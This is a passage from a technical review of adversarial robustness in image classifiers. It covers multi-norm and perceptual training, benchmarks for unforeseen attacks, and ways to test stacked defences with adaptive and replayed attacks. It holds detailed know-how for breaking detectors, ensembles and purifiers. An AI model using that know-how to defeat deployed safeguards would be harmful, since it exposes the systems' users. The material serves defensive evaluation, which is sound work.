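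An ℓ1 budget of 12 (on the sum of the absolute changes) lets an attacker turn 12 values from black to white, a change with a Euclidean length of about 3.5. If the attacker spreads the same budget evenly over the image, each value moves by only one step out of 255. An ℓ1 attack therefore differs most from the changes used in ℓ∞ training when it changes a few values by a large amount.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) tested the same CIFAR-10 networks under all three norms. For the last column, they counted an image as broken if any attack broke it. The figures are percentages.

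| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The ℓ∞-trained network is almost as accurate under ℓ2 attacks as the ℓ2-trained network, as expected from the geometry. It does much worse under ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ2-trained network loses more than half its accuracy when the attacker switches to ℓ∞. The ℓ1-trained network fails even against ℓ1 attacks. It resists PGD reasonably well, but attacks that use only its predicted labels break it, so its training probably produced gradient masking.

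Gradient masking can also make a model look more robust under a new norm than it is. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found this in an MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Its first layer had learned filters that output zero until a pixel value exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black (value 0), so no allowed ℓ∞ change to them can activate those filters. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a single pixel past 0.3, but the gradient is zero until the pixel reaches that value, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Tests under a new norm should therefore include an attack that doesn't use gradients.

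### Rotation, translation and warping

A small rotation or shift can change many pixel values by large amounts while leaving the picture easy to recognise. Tramèr and Boneh searched rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels for each image. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but only about 9% under this search. An ordinary network kept 5.9% under the search, so the ℓ∞ training barely helped. A network trained on rotations and shifts kept about 83% under the search and 0% under ℓ∞ attack.

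The rotation attack leaves black areas at the edges of the image, so it is easy to detect. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a system could send images with such areas to the rotation-trained network and all others to the ℓ∞-trained one. This would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, even though neither network resists both. A tester can make the images harder to sort this way by filling the black areas with matching colours.

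Warping moves different parts of the image by different amounts. Even a tiny movement can change a pixel's value by more than an ℓ∞ budget allows. If a black pixel next to a white one takes its new value from a point a tenth of a pixel towards the white side, its value rises by about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual budget.

In a much-revised version of Kang and colleagues' paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested ImageNet models against warping and other changes. Their attacks use PGD to adjust the settings of a transformation rather than the pixel values directly. Elastic adjusts how far each point moves, Snow adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes, and Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons and adjusts their colour and edges. JPEG changes the strengths of wave patterns in the compressed image. The table gives accuracy in percentages, with PGD at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ column.

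| Model and training | Clean | ℓ∞ | Elastic | Snow | Kaleidoscope | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 0.3 | 39.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 23.8 | 30.2 | 2.5 | 39.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 4.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
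| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 42.6 | 14.2 | 46.2 | 14.3 |

Adversarial training makes a ResNet-50 a little more robust to warping. But the two large modern networks without adversarial training do much better against warping than any of the adversarially trained ones, even though one of them, ConvNeXt-V2-large, has no ℓ∞ robustness. A tester therefore can't infer how robust a network is to warping from its ℓ∞ score.

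### Weather, colour and patches

In the Snow and Fog attacks, the attacker chooses the weather settings that cause the most damage, rather than picking them at random. Adversarial training helps against Snow, where the ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt is the most accurate model in the table. Fog is harder to defend against. Kang and colleagues found that ℓ2 training substantially improved results against every held-out attack except Fog.

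Random corruption is a much easier test. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that its method, which combines several separately trained learners into one model, did consistently better than other adversarial training methods on CIFAR images with unfamiliar blurring, brightness changes and other corruptions. However, Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy under random corruption correlates with accuracy under unoptimised versions of their attacks, while the optimised versions behave more like norm-bounded attacks. The *Generalist++* results are therefore evidence of better performance under random corruption, but not of resistance to an attacker who chooses the corruption.

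Patch attacks differ even more from the changes used in ℓ∞ training. Suppose an attacker can set a square of 5 by 5 pixels to any colours. The square covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image but contains 75 values, each of which can change by up to 1. The Euclidean length of the change can therefore reach √75 ≈ 8.7, more than 17 times an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Of the ImageNet attacks above, Kaleidoscope is the most similar to a patch because it covers parts of the image with coloured shapes. The best adversarially trained model in the table kept only 2.5% accuracy under Kaleidoscope.

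ℓ0 training, which limits how many values change but not by how much, is a better match for patches. Two of the CIFAR-10 defences in Scionis and colleagues' collection use it, with a budget of 120. A model that resisted every change to any 120 values would also resist every 6 by 6 patch, which contains 108. The tester still needs to run a patch attack, because ℓ0 training doesn't guarantee that the model reached this level of robustness.

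### How the benchmarks score a model

Kang and colleagues built the first version of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for attacks absent from training. Its overall score, mUAR, averages UAR over ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor (which covers the image with striped noise). They trained 48 models, each against one of eight attacks, and varied the training budget.

Heavier ℓ∞ training improved the ℓ∞ result but eventually made the other results worse. As the training budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the score under ℓ∞ rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while mUAR fell from 42.3 to 37.5, and then to 31.8 at 32/255. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen a model that was weaker against other attacks. The best ℓ2-trained network reached an mUAR of 50.7, compared with 14.0 for ordinary training. That still left a lot of room for improvement, since networks trained on a particular attack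 usually scored above 80 against it.

Kaufmann and colleagues replaced mUAR with a simpler score, UA2. It is the average accuracy over eight attacks at one size each:

UA2 = (1/8) · Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f).

The eight kinds of change are Elastic, Snow, Kaleidoscope, JPEG, Gabor, Wood, Glitch and Pixel. Wood overlays rings like those in timber, Glitch shifts colour channels within horizontal bars, and Pixel makes parts of the image blocky. A human study checked that the pictures remained recognisable after changes of the sizes used. DINOv2 scored 27.7%, the ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt 22.3% and an ordinary ResNet-50 1.6%.

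They recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ because it gave a ResNet-50 a UA2, which averages accuracy over eight attacks, of 13.9% instead of 10.0%. That advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven, the ℓ2-trained network averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained network 10.4%. The earlier mUAR results favour ℓ2 more broadly, so the recommendation may still be sound, but the ResNet-50 result alone doesn't support it.

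*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 CIFAR-10 models under nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. The nine are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, colour shifts, two kinds of warping, two JPEG attacks, and changes limited by LPIPS, which measures visual difference by comparing network features. The benchmark divides a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. If the model is 30% accurate and the ResNet-18 is 60% accurate, the ratio is 50%. One score is the average of these ratios over all 180 attacks, and another is the lowest ratio.

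The best average was 67.76, for a network trained on three norms with additional data. A network trained on ℓ2 alone, with a million synthetic images, scored nearly as high, at 65.44. The best worst-case score was only 3.30, so every model did worse than random guessing under at least one attack. Warping was generally the hardest attack. The worst-case score is each model's result under the one attack that hurts it most across all images, so it is less strict than taking the worst result for each image.

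Dai and colleagues also compute a stability constant, to detect sudden drops in accuracy just outside the training attacks. It is the largest value of

(difference in accuracy) / (difference in attack difficulty)

between a training attack and any other attack of nearly equal difficulty. The error of a ResNet-18 trained on an attack serves as its difficulty. The top model on the average score has a constant of about 1,901, and the ℓ2-trained model 458. These numbers are hard to interpret because the denominator can be tiny. If two attacks differ in difficulty by 0.01 points and in the model's accuracy by 19 points, the ratio is 1,900, even though small errors in the measured difficulty could change it completely.

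Some design and training choices that help against a familiar attack don't help against unfamiliar ones. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whereas larger networks usually do better on RobustBench. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and the drop was mainly due to elastic warping.

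### Training on several norms

Training on more kinds of change may not make a model robust to all of them, because Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one kind can rule out robustness to another. In their example, each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which usually matches the class, and many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, centred on +0.03 for the positive class and −0.03 for the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sign of their sum matches it 99.9% of the time.

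An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift all the weak features to look like the other class, but can barely change the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can barely change the sum of the weak ones. An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features centre on −0.03 could therefore be a positive input after an ℓ∞ attack or a negative input after an ℓ1 attack, and no classifier can distinguish the two. This makes the error rate averaged over the two attacks at least 50%, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

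Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. The trade-off they measured on real images, which are more complicated than this example, was milder. They tried two ways of training on several kinds of attack. The "max" method makes one adversarial example of each kind and trains on the one with the highest loss, while the "avg" method trains on all of them. With either method, the computation needed to make the examples grows in proportion to the number of kinds. With seven PGD steps per kind, three kinds need 21 attack gradients per training step instead of seven.

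On CIFAR-10, separate networks kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 66.2% under ℓ1 attack. If there were no trade-off, a single network could keep up to 66.2% when the attacker chose between the two attacks for each image, but the "max" network kept 61.1%. It was 100% accurate on its training examples, so its difficulty was generalising to new images.

Maini and colleagues developed a third method, multi steepest descent (MSD), which makes a single adversarial example for all the norms. At each step, it tries an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 move from the current image and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The table continues their CIFAR-10 comparison, in percentages.

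| Training on all three norms | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Avg | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD's accuracy was less than 3 points below that of the network trained on ℓ∞ alone under ℓ∞ attacks, but three times as high when the attacker could use any norm. This gain was measured on kinds of attack included in training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained vision transformers on the same three norms and also reported lower robust accuracy under multi-norm attacks, though larger training sets and clearer class signals reduced the errors.

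Held-out attacks test how much of the gain generalises. When Kang and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, the best mUAR rose only from 50.7 to 50.9, and training took twice the computation of ℓ2 training. Kaufmann and colleagues report a larger gain on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, from 21.4% to 51.1%, for a method by Madaan and colleagues that learns which perturbations to train on. But Kaufmann and colleagues also report 45.8% for an ℓ2-trained network with the same architecture, and against that baseline the gain would be about 5 points. They also report 51.2% for ℓ2 training and 51.5% for ℓ∞ training with about 50 million generated images. Adding training data may therefore improve robustness to unseen attacks as much as adding norms does.

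### Perceptual training and augmentation

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to cover all small visual changes with one threat model. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), trains a model on the worst images an attack can find within a set LPIPS distance of the originals, instead of limiting the attack by a norm on pixel values. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that this limit closely approximates the changes people can't see, and that the defence therefore generalises to unforeseen attacks.

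Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet classes, with all eight of their attacks held out. PAT scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-based training. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's higher-level features raised the score to 29.5%. PAT-trained models also had the two best worst-case scores in MultiRobustBench, 3.30 and 3.04, but their clean accuracy was only about 72%, compared with 92% for the ℓ2-trained model that came second on the average score. PAT seems to generalise better, but not nearly well enough to cover every change a person would miss.

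Data augmentation takes less compute than adversarial training because it doesn't require an attack during training. AugMix, which randomly mixes altered versions of each image, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Augmentation also works alongside adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, which mixes other pictures such as fractals into the training images, to ℓ∞ training at 4/255. This raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone reached a UA2 of only 15.0%, so most of the robustness still depended on adversarial training.

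### Retraining as attacks appear

A developer can also wait for new attacks and retrain on each one. For example, according to Kang and colleagues, advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Retraining protects against attacks already in use, but the model stays exposed to each new attack until the developer notices it and deploys a retrained model.

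If the developer trains only on the latest attack, the model may lose its resistance to earlier ones, but if they keep every attack in the training, each round takes more computation than the last. The trade-off between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 suggests that adding some attacks will also lower robustness to older ones. Fine-tuning an existing robust network, which Croce and Hein proposed for norm-bounded attacks in 2022, should take less computation than starting again, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

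The multi-norm training experiments above trained each model once, so they don't measure how well repeated retraining prepares a model for the next attack. To measure this, a tester could order known attacks by publication date, train on the first few, test on the next, add it to the training and repeat. The held-out score in each round is the accuracy under the new attack before retraining, since the score after retraining shows only how well the model resists an attack it has trained on. The tester should also rerun all the earlier attacks in each round to check whether the model has lost robustness to them.

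### Keeping an attack held out

An attack is held out only if it had no influence on the defence. Dai and colleagues express this with a knowledge set, which contains every attack the developer used in choosing the model. This includes attacks used to select settings or decide when to stop training, even if the model never trained on them. If a developer trains 20 models on ℓ∞ examples and keeps the one that does best against the Snow attack, Snow is no longer held out.

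Kaufmann and colleagues make it easier to test models on attacks absent from training. They provide 19 attacks and score models on only eight, so developers can use the other eleven for tuning. Testers should still group the attacks by what they do, because two attacks with different names can be nearly the same. Training on one kind of warping and testing on another is useful, but it shows little about how a model handles attacks unlike either one.

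Ordinary data augmentation can also expose a model to changes that resemble a test attack. PixMix adds complex patterns to training images, and several attacks in ImageNet-UA also overlay patterns, so the gain from PixMix may depend partly on this resemblance. A tester can check by reporting results for each attack separately and seeing whether the gain also appears for attacks such as Elastic, which only warps the existing image. MultiRobustBench lists the share of its attacks that each model was trained on, from about 0.6% to 11.6% for its leading entries, but its scores include those attacks, which a strictly held-out score would exclude.

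Published attacks gradually stop being unforeseen as developers learn about them. For a stricter test, a red team can write a new attack and keep it private until the developer has frozen the model. It should then tune the attack as strongly as it can against the finished model, since the rule limits only what the developer knows. It should also test changes of different sizes, because Kang and colleagues found that an ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist small elastic changes but failed against larger ones. At every size, people must still be able to recognise the picture.

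### When a failure breaks the claim

A successful rotation doesn't refute a claim limited to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, but the tester should still measure each successful example in the claimed norm. A successful colour shift that changes no value by more than 5/255, for example, is within the budget and counts against the claim.

Tramèr and Boneh also attacked their "max" network with mixtures of a reduced rotation or shift and a reduced ℓ∞ change, such as half of each budget. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7%, when the attacker had to choose one kind of change, to 56.0%. The higher figure therefore applies only to attacks that use one kind of change at a time. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

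Broader claims are easier to refute. One strong held-out attack is enough to refute a claim that a model resists unforeseen attacks in general, or every change that people can't see, provided the attack fits the claim's description. But a claim that one training method generalises better than another can be true even if both models do badly. PAT's advantage on ImageNet-UA supports a claim of this second kind.

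A narrow robustness claim can also be correct and still leave a system open to attack. If attackers can rotate and shift images, the defender of Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network needs a threat model that includes those changes, and 71.0% is the wrong figure for deciding whether to deploy it.

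## Testing the layers separately and then together

A developer who uses all three defence layers will probably report a single robust accuracy for the whole stack. That figure doesn't show which layers contribute to the robustness. Suppose preprocessing, an ensemble and adversarial training together keep 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Adversarial training alone can reach about that level, so the other two layers may add running time but no robustness. One of them may also be masking gradients, in which case the true robust accuracy is below 50%.

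Testers have to switch layers off and compare the results to find out whether each layer adds robustness. Even a single defence needs a baseline for comparison. Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the 13 defences they studied added no robustness, because an adaptive attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to that of a baseline model.

### The eight combinations

Turning each of the three layers on or off gives eight combinations, from the undefended model to the full stack. All eight need the same test images, norm and budget. With the ensemble off, its most robust member should decide alone, since a weaker one would exaggerate the ensemble's benefit. With adversarial training off, the same networks get ordinary training. If the developer trained the classifiers on preprocessed images, the combinations without preprocessing need classifiers trained on unprocessed images. Otherwise,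 removing preprocessing lowers accuracy simply because the test images no longer match the classifier's training images.

Each combination needs its own adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues require an adaptive attack to take account of any change made to a defence after an earlier evaluation, and adding a layer is such a change. Against the full stack, the attacker tries to raise

E[L(f₁(t(x′)), …, f_M(t(x′)), y)], averaging over t,

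where t is a random draw of the preprocessing, f₁ to f_M are the adversarially trained members, and L is the joint loss for the ensemble's aggregation rule. BPDA supplies a gradient wherever t lacks a useful one. With preprocessing off, t disappears from the formula, and with the ensemble off, only one f remains.

The tester then saves the altered images from all eight attacks and runs each set through the other seven combinations. An image counts as broken for a combination if any of its eight versions fools that combination. An adversarial example is valid wherever it came from, as long as it stays within the budget, and the simpler combinations often have better gradients. The 56 extra replays take little computation next to the eight attacks. (If a layer is random, the tester should pick one version of each image before scoring it on fresh draws.)

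The replayed images must be real attempts to fool the model. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested a defence that added a neural ODE block to an adversarially trained network. Its developers had replayed AutoAttack's examples from the original network, but AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever it fails, so 53.9% of the replayed images were clean. The defence's accuracy on the full replayed set was 60.9%. Croce and colleagues ran APGD on every image and kept the result even when it hadn't fooled the original network. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, below that of the network without the block.

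### Reading a layer's contribution

The figures below are invented, for 1,000 test images. The last column includes the examples found against the other seven combinations.

| Layers switched on | Accuracy under own attack (%) | Accuracy with replayed examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Preprocessing | 22 | 4 |
| Ensemble | 3 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 50 | 49 |
| Preprocessing, ensemble | 35 | 6 |
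| Preprocessing, adversarial training | 58 | 48 |
| Ensemble, adversarial training | 52 | 51 |
| All three | 63 | 50 |

A layer's contribution is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it, with the other layers unchanged. Each layer has four contributions, one for each on/off combination of the other two. Under the separate attacks, preprocessing adds 22 points to the undefended model and 11 to the ensemble with adversarial training. On the replayed examples, these gains fall to 4 and −1 points, which means preprocessing had mostly been obstructing the attacks. The ensemble adds 2 points in every combination. Adversarial training adds between 44 and 49, so nearly all the stack's robustness comes from it.

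Preprocessing's four contributions average +1.5 points here, but it never helps a system that already has adversarial training. Before deployment, a developer most needs to know how much a layer adds to the stack that will run, which the average hides. The same table should include clean accuracy and running time, because a layer that adds 2 points under attack may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs by more than that.

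Small differences may be due to chance. Because every combination is tested on the same images, the tester can count those on which two combinations give different results. If, out of 1,000 images, 30 survive the attack only with the layer and 20 survive only without it, the gain is 10 images, or 1 percentage point. Its standard error is about √(30 + 20)/1,000, or 0.7 percentage points, so the layer may well add nothing.

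### Why block rates do not multiply

It is tempting to skip most of this work by testing each layer once and multiplying the results. Suppose each of three layers stops 80% of 1,000 stored adversarial examples. If the layers failed independently, the number getting through all three would be

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8.

If all three fail on the same examples, 200 get through. Both outcomes fit the same three block rates.

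For two layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the examples, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. So 120 of the 1,000 examples get past both layers, three times the 40 that independence predicts. A positive correlation is likely because some images lie closer to a class boundary than others and are easier to push across it, whatever the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, report the same pattern in language-model safeguards, where combining rates measured one layer at a time underestimated how often attacks passed the whole stack.

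Measuring the correlation still doesn't give the stack's robust accuracy, because an attacker isn't limited to the stored examples. Suppose the layers really are independent, and any one altered version of an image has a 0.8% chance of passing all three. An attacker who tries 300 unrelated versions of the same image has a

1 − 0.992³⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

chance that at least one gets through. That attacker is only guessing. An adaptive attacker uses gradients to look for inputs on which all the layers fail, and the block rates contain no information about how many such inputs exist.

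### Three stacks of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran this kind of joint attack on three combined defences. They sampled 100 test images from each dataset, discarded those the model misclassified, and used Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack to look for the smallest change that worked.

Feature squeezing, by Xu et al., classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the three sets of class probabilities differ too much, it rejects the image as adversarial. The two methods should complement each other, since reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. To attack this defence, He et al. computed gradients through only the original and smoothed copies, because reducing colours leaves no gradient, but they checked every candidate image against the full detector.

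The second defence, by Abbasi and Gagné, combines one general classifier with a group of specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. With ten classes, there are 21 models. The attack minimised the size of the change plus a penalty for each model that could predict the target class but didn't. Its examples made all of those models predict the same wrong label, so the ensemble's confidence was as high as it could be.

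The third stack joined three detectors, by Gong, Metzen and Feinman and their colleagues, that nobody had designed to work together. It rejects an image if any detector objects. Let Dⱼ(x) be detector j's score, which is positive when it objects, and let D(x) be the highest of the three. He and colleagues added an extra "adversarial" class to the classifier's N ordinary ones and gave it the score

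(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ,

where F(x)ᵢ is the classifier's logit for ordinary class i. When a detector objects, D(x) + 1 exceeds 1, so the extra class beats all the others (provided the highest logit is positive). The attacker can then treat the whole stack as a single classifier and look for any wrong class except the extra one.

All three attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

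| Stack | Data | No defence | Strongest part alone | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Generalist and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The distances are better evidence than the 100% success rate, because the attack had no fixed budget and could keep enlarging the change. On MNIST, feature squeezing more than tripled the change an attacker needed, to the equivalent of turning about 23 pixels from black to white. He et al. call this very small, but under a tight ℓ2 budget the stack could have looked quite robust. Most of the increase came from reducing the colours, and adding smoothing raised the distance by only 23%. They also note that MNIST suits this defence unusually well, because its digits are already nearly black and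 white.

On CIFAR-10, the full feature-squeezing stack was, oddly, easier to fool than colour reduction alone. This may be because the detector compares probabilities and doesn't require the squeezed copies to be classified correctly. Or the attack on colour reduction alone may have been weak, because it had no gradient through the rounding and relied on finding working images by chance. Testing the examples that fooled the full stack against colour reduction alone would have helped settle the question.

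He and colleagues did replay examples between the three detectors. The table shows how often examples made against one detector also fooled another.

| Made against | Fooled Gong (%) | Fooled Metzen (%) | Fooled Feinman (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| Metzen | 51 | 100 | 92 |
| Feinman | 21 | 18 | 100 |

They give this transfer as a reason the stack was weak, but it is only part of the explanation, because more than half of Gong's examples failed against Metzen's detector. A tester with only these figures would have expected the stack to stop many attacks. But the joint attack fooled all three detectors on every image, with a change only about 60% larger than the change needed to fool the undefended network.

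### Adding preprocessing to adversarial training

He and colleagues combined weak parts, so their results don't show whether a weak layer can help a strong one. For four of the nine ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the developers had proposed combining the method with adversarial training. One was PixelDefend, the purifier that kept 9% accuracy with an ordinary classifier instead of the claimed 46%. It uses a generative model to replace each input with a more probable image nearby, on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable images. When Athalye and colleagues put it in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone. Adversarial training with thermometer encoding produced a less robust classifier than adversarial training alone.

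More recently, Croce and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine test-time defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on every input, and also reported the accuracy of each underlying classifier. Five used a classifier that was already robust. Of these, four alter the image before classifying it, and the neural ODE block by Kang and colleagues (a different Kang from the one behind ImageNet-UA) changes the network's internal computation. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percentages.

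| Added defence | Classifier alone | With defence, as reported | With defence, re-tested | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 53.9 | 57.8 | 52.2 | 2× |
| Wu | 63.0 | 65.7 | 61.0 | 46× |
| Alfarra | 66.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Hwang | 49.3 | 52.7 | 43.8 | 40× |
| Mao | 59.4 | 63.8 | 58.4 | 407× |

None of the five defenses improved on the classifier it was meant to protect, and four made it worse. The developers' figures look respectable because most of the measured robustness came from the classifier, and the rest reflected a weak attack on the added defense. Comparing each defended classifier with the classifier alone, using equally careful attacks, would have shown this.

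Purification helped more when the classifier had no robustness of its own. A purifier by Yoon and colleagues raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, although its developers had reported 69.7% and it took 176 times as long to run. Preprocessing and adversarial training may therefore provide largely overlapping protection. One possible reason is that fooling a robust classifier usually takes a coarser, more visible change, which a purifier is likely to keep as part of the image.

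Kassis and colleagues report, in a single sentence, a test of diffusion purification combined with adversarial training. Their low-frequency attack left an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 0.78% accuracy. The only indication that purification was on is the word "DiffPure" in brackets. If it was on, the fair comparison is with the 2.73% accuracy that the same architecture kept behind DiffPure with ordinary training. These figures amount to two and seven correctly classified images out of 256, so adversarial training made no visible difference.

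That attack had no norm bound, so norm-based adversarial training doesn't prepare a model for it. The result shows that the pair fails against smooth changes, but not how much accuracy it keeps at 8/255, where adversarial training is strongest, or how the adversarially trained classifier does under the same attack without purification. Testing the full set of combinations would include both comparisons.

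### The stack nobody has re-tested

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is the closest published defense to a stack of all three layers. It combines random preprocessing with an ensemble, and its developers reported higher accuracy when they added adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tested only the version without adversarial training, because the developers hadn't released the stronger models or the code to train them. The 11% they found on CIFAR-10 therefore applies to only two layers. Based on the results above, the three-layer version should keep roughly the robustness that adversarial training provides, but nobody has published an adaptive test of it.

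In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) gives a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the self-ensemble that combines all 54 layers of its network. Zhang and colleagues measured about 14% for the smaller version. Fort also showed two successful adversarial images to a lecture audience, who mostly picked the attacker's label from a short list of classes. If a change alters what people see, the model's answer shouldn't count as a mistake. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, but a tester can check by looking at a sample of the saved examples.

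### The order of work

The red team should start with the undefended model. An ordinary network's accuracy should fall to about 0% at the usual perturbation budgets. If it doesn't, the attack code is faulty and its results can't be trusted. This test takes minutes and provides the first set of examples to replay against the defenses.

Next, the team adds each layer on its own to the undefended model and adapts the attack to it. The team should look for signs of gradient masking at this stage, when only one layer could be causing them. Once the attacks on single layers work, the team combines them to attack pairs of layers and then the full stack. If accuracy under attack was low with a layer alone but jumps when that layer joins the others, the team should first suspect the combined attack.

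An attack on a larger combination of layers can start from the images that broke a smaller one. This saves time, but the code must still measure the total change from the original photograph. The first re-test of "Ensemble everything everywhere" did not do this, and Fort found that the largest change had grown from 8 steps on the 0–255 scale to about 31 after four of up to 20 rounds.

The team should also prepare its adversarial examples with any parts of the system that have no security purpose removed or replaced by smooth approximations. A production system may convert file formats, round its confidence scores for display or resize images to save memory. Any of these steps can block a gradient and make an attack fail, even though the developer never claimed it as a defence. The team then restores every part and scores the saved images on the real system. The same approach works on a defence's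 own parts, as when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average. If the examples stop working once a part is restored, the team needs to find out whether that part resists attacks or has only changed which examples succeed.

### The case for layering

Developers still have reasonable arguments for stacking defences. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that no two or three image transformations work against every kind of attack, but that many weak defences together can stop attacks that some of them miss. It combines preprocessing with an ensemble by training a separate classifier for each transformation and letting them vote. The argument is sound if the attacker's method is already fixed, but an attacker who can see the whole vote will look for a change that works across the transformations. The results from He and colleagues suggest that such a change usually exists.

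Some recent evidence favours combining defences. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs combinations of defences and compares each with the same combination minus one part. It was used on more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10, covering threats such as data poisoning and model theft as well as adversarial examples. Two defences against adversarial examples, one applied during training and one afterwards, did better together by more than 5%. But the measure is the share of a set of adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly, so the gain would hold against an adaptive attacker only if new attacks designed for the pair did no better than that set.

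Another argument for extra layers is that they make attacks slower. Athalye and colleagues reject this as a measure of robustness, arguing that a defence does not become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra time can still matter for a deployed system. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, one attack step through DiffPure took about 17 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, so 100 steps take nearly half an hour. That would deter someone who needs a million altered images, but not someone who needs one. The defender needs more than five seconds to purify an image once and about 27 seconds for a vote over 128 copies, and has to do this for every input, not just the ones that have been attacked.

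Layers may help more against attackers who don't know about all of them, and the replays already measure this. Replaying examples made against only the adversarially trained model on the full stack simulates an attacker who doesn't know about the preprocessing or the ensemble. If the stack is 70% accurate on those examples and 50% accurate in the full test, 20 points depend on the attacker not knowing about those layers. The developer can report both numbers and use the 50% as the robustness claim. The gap may close quickly, since attackers can often identify preprocessing with a few dozen queries.

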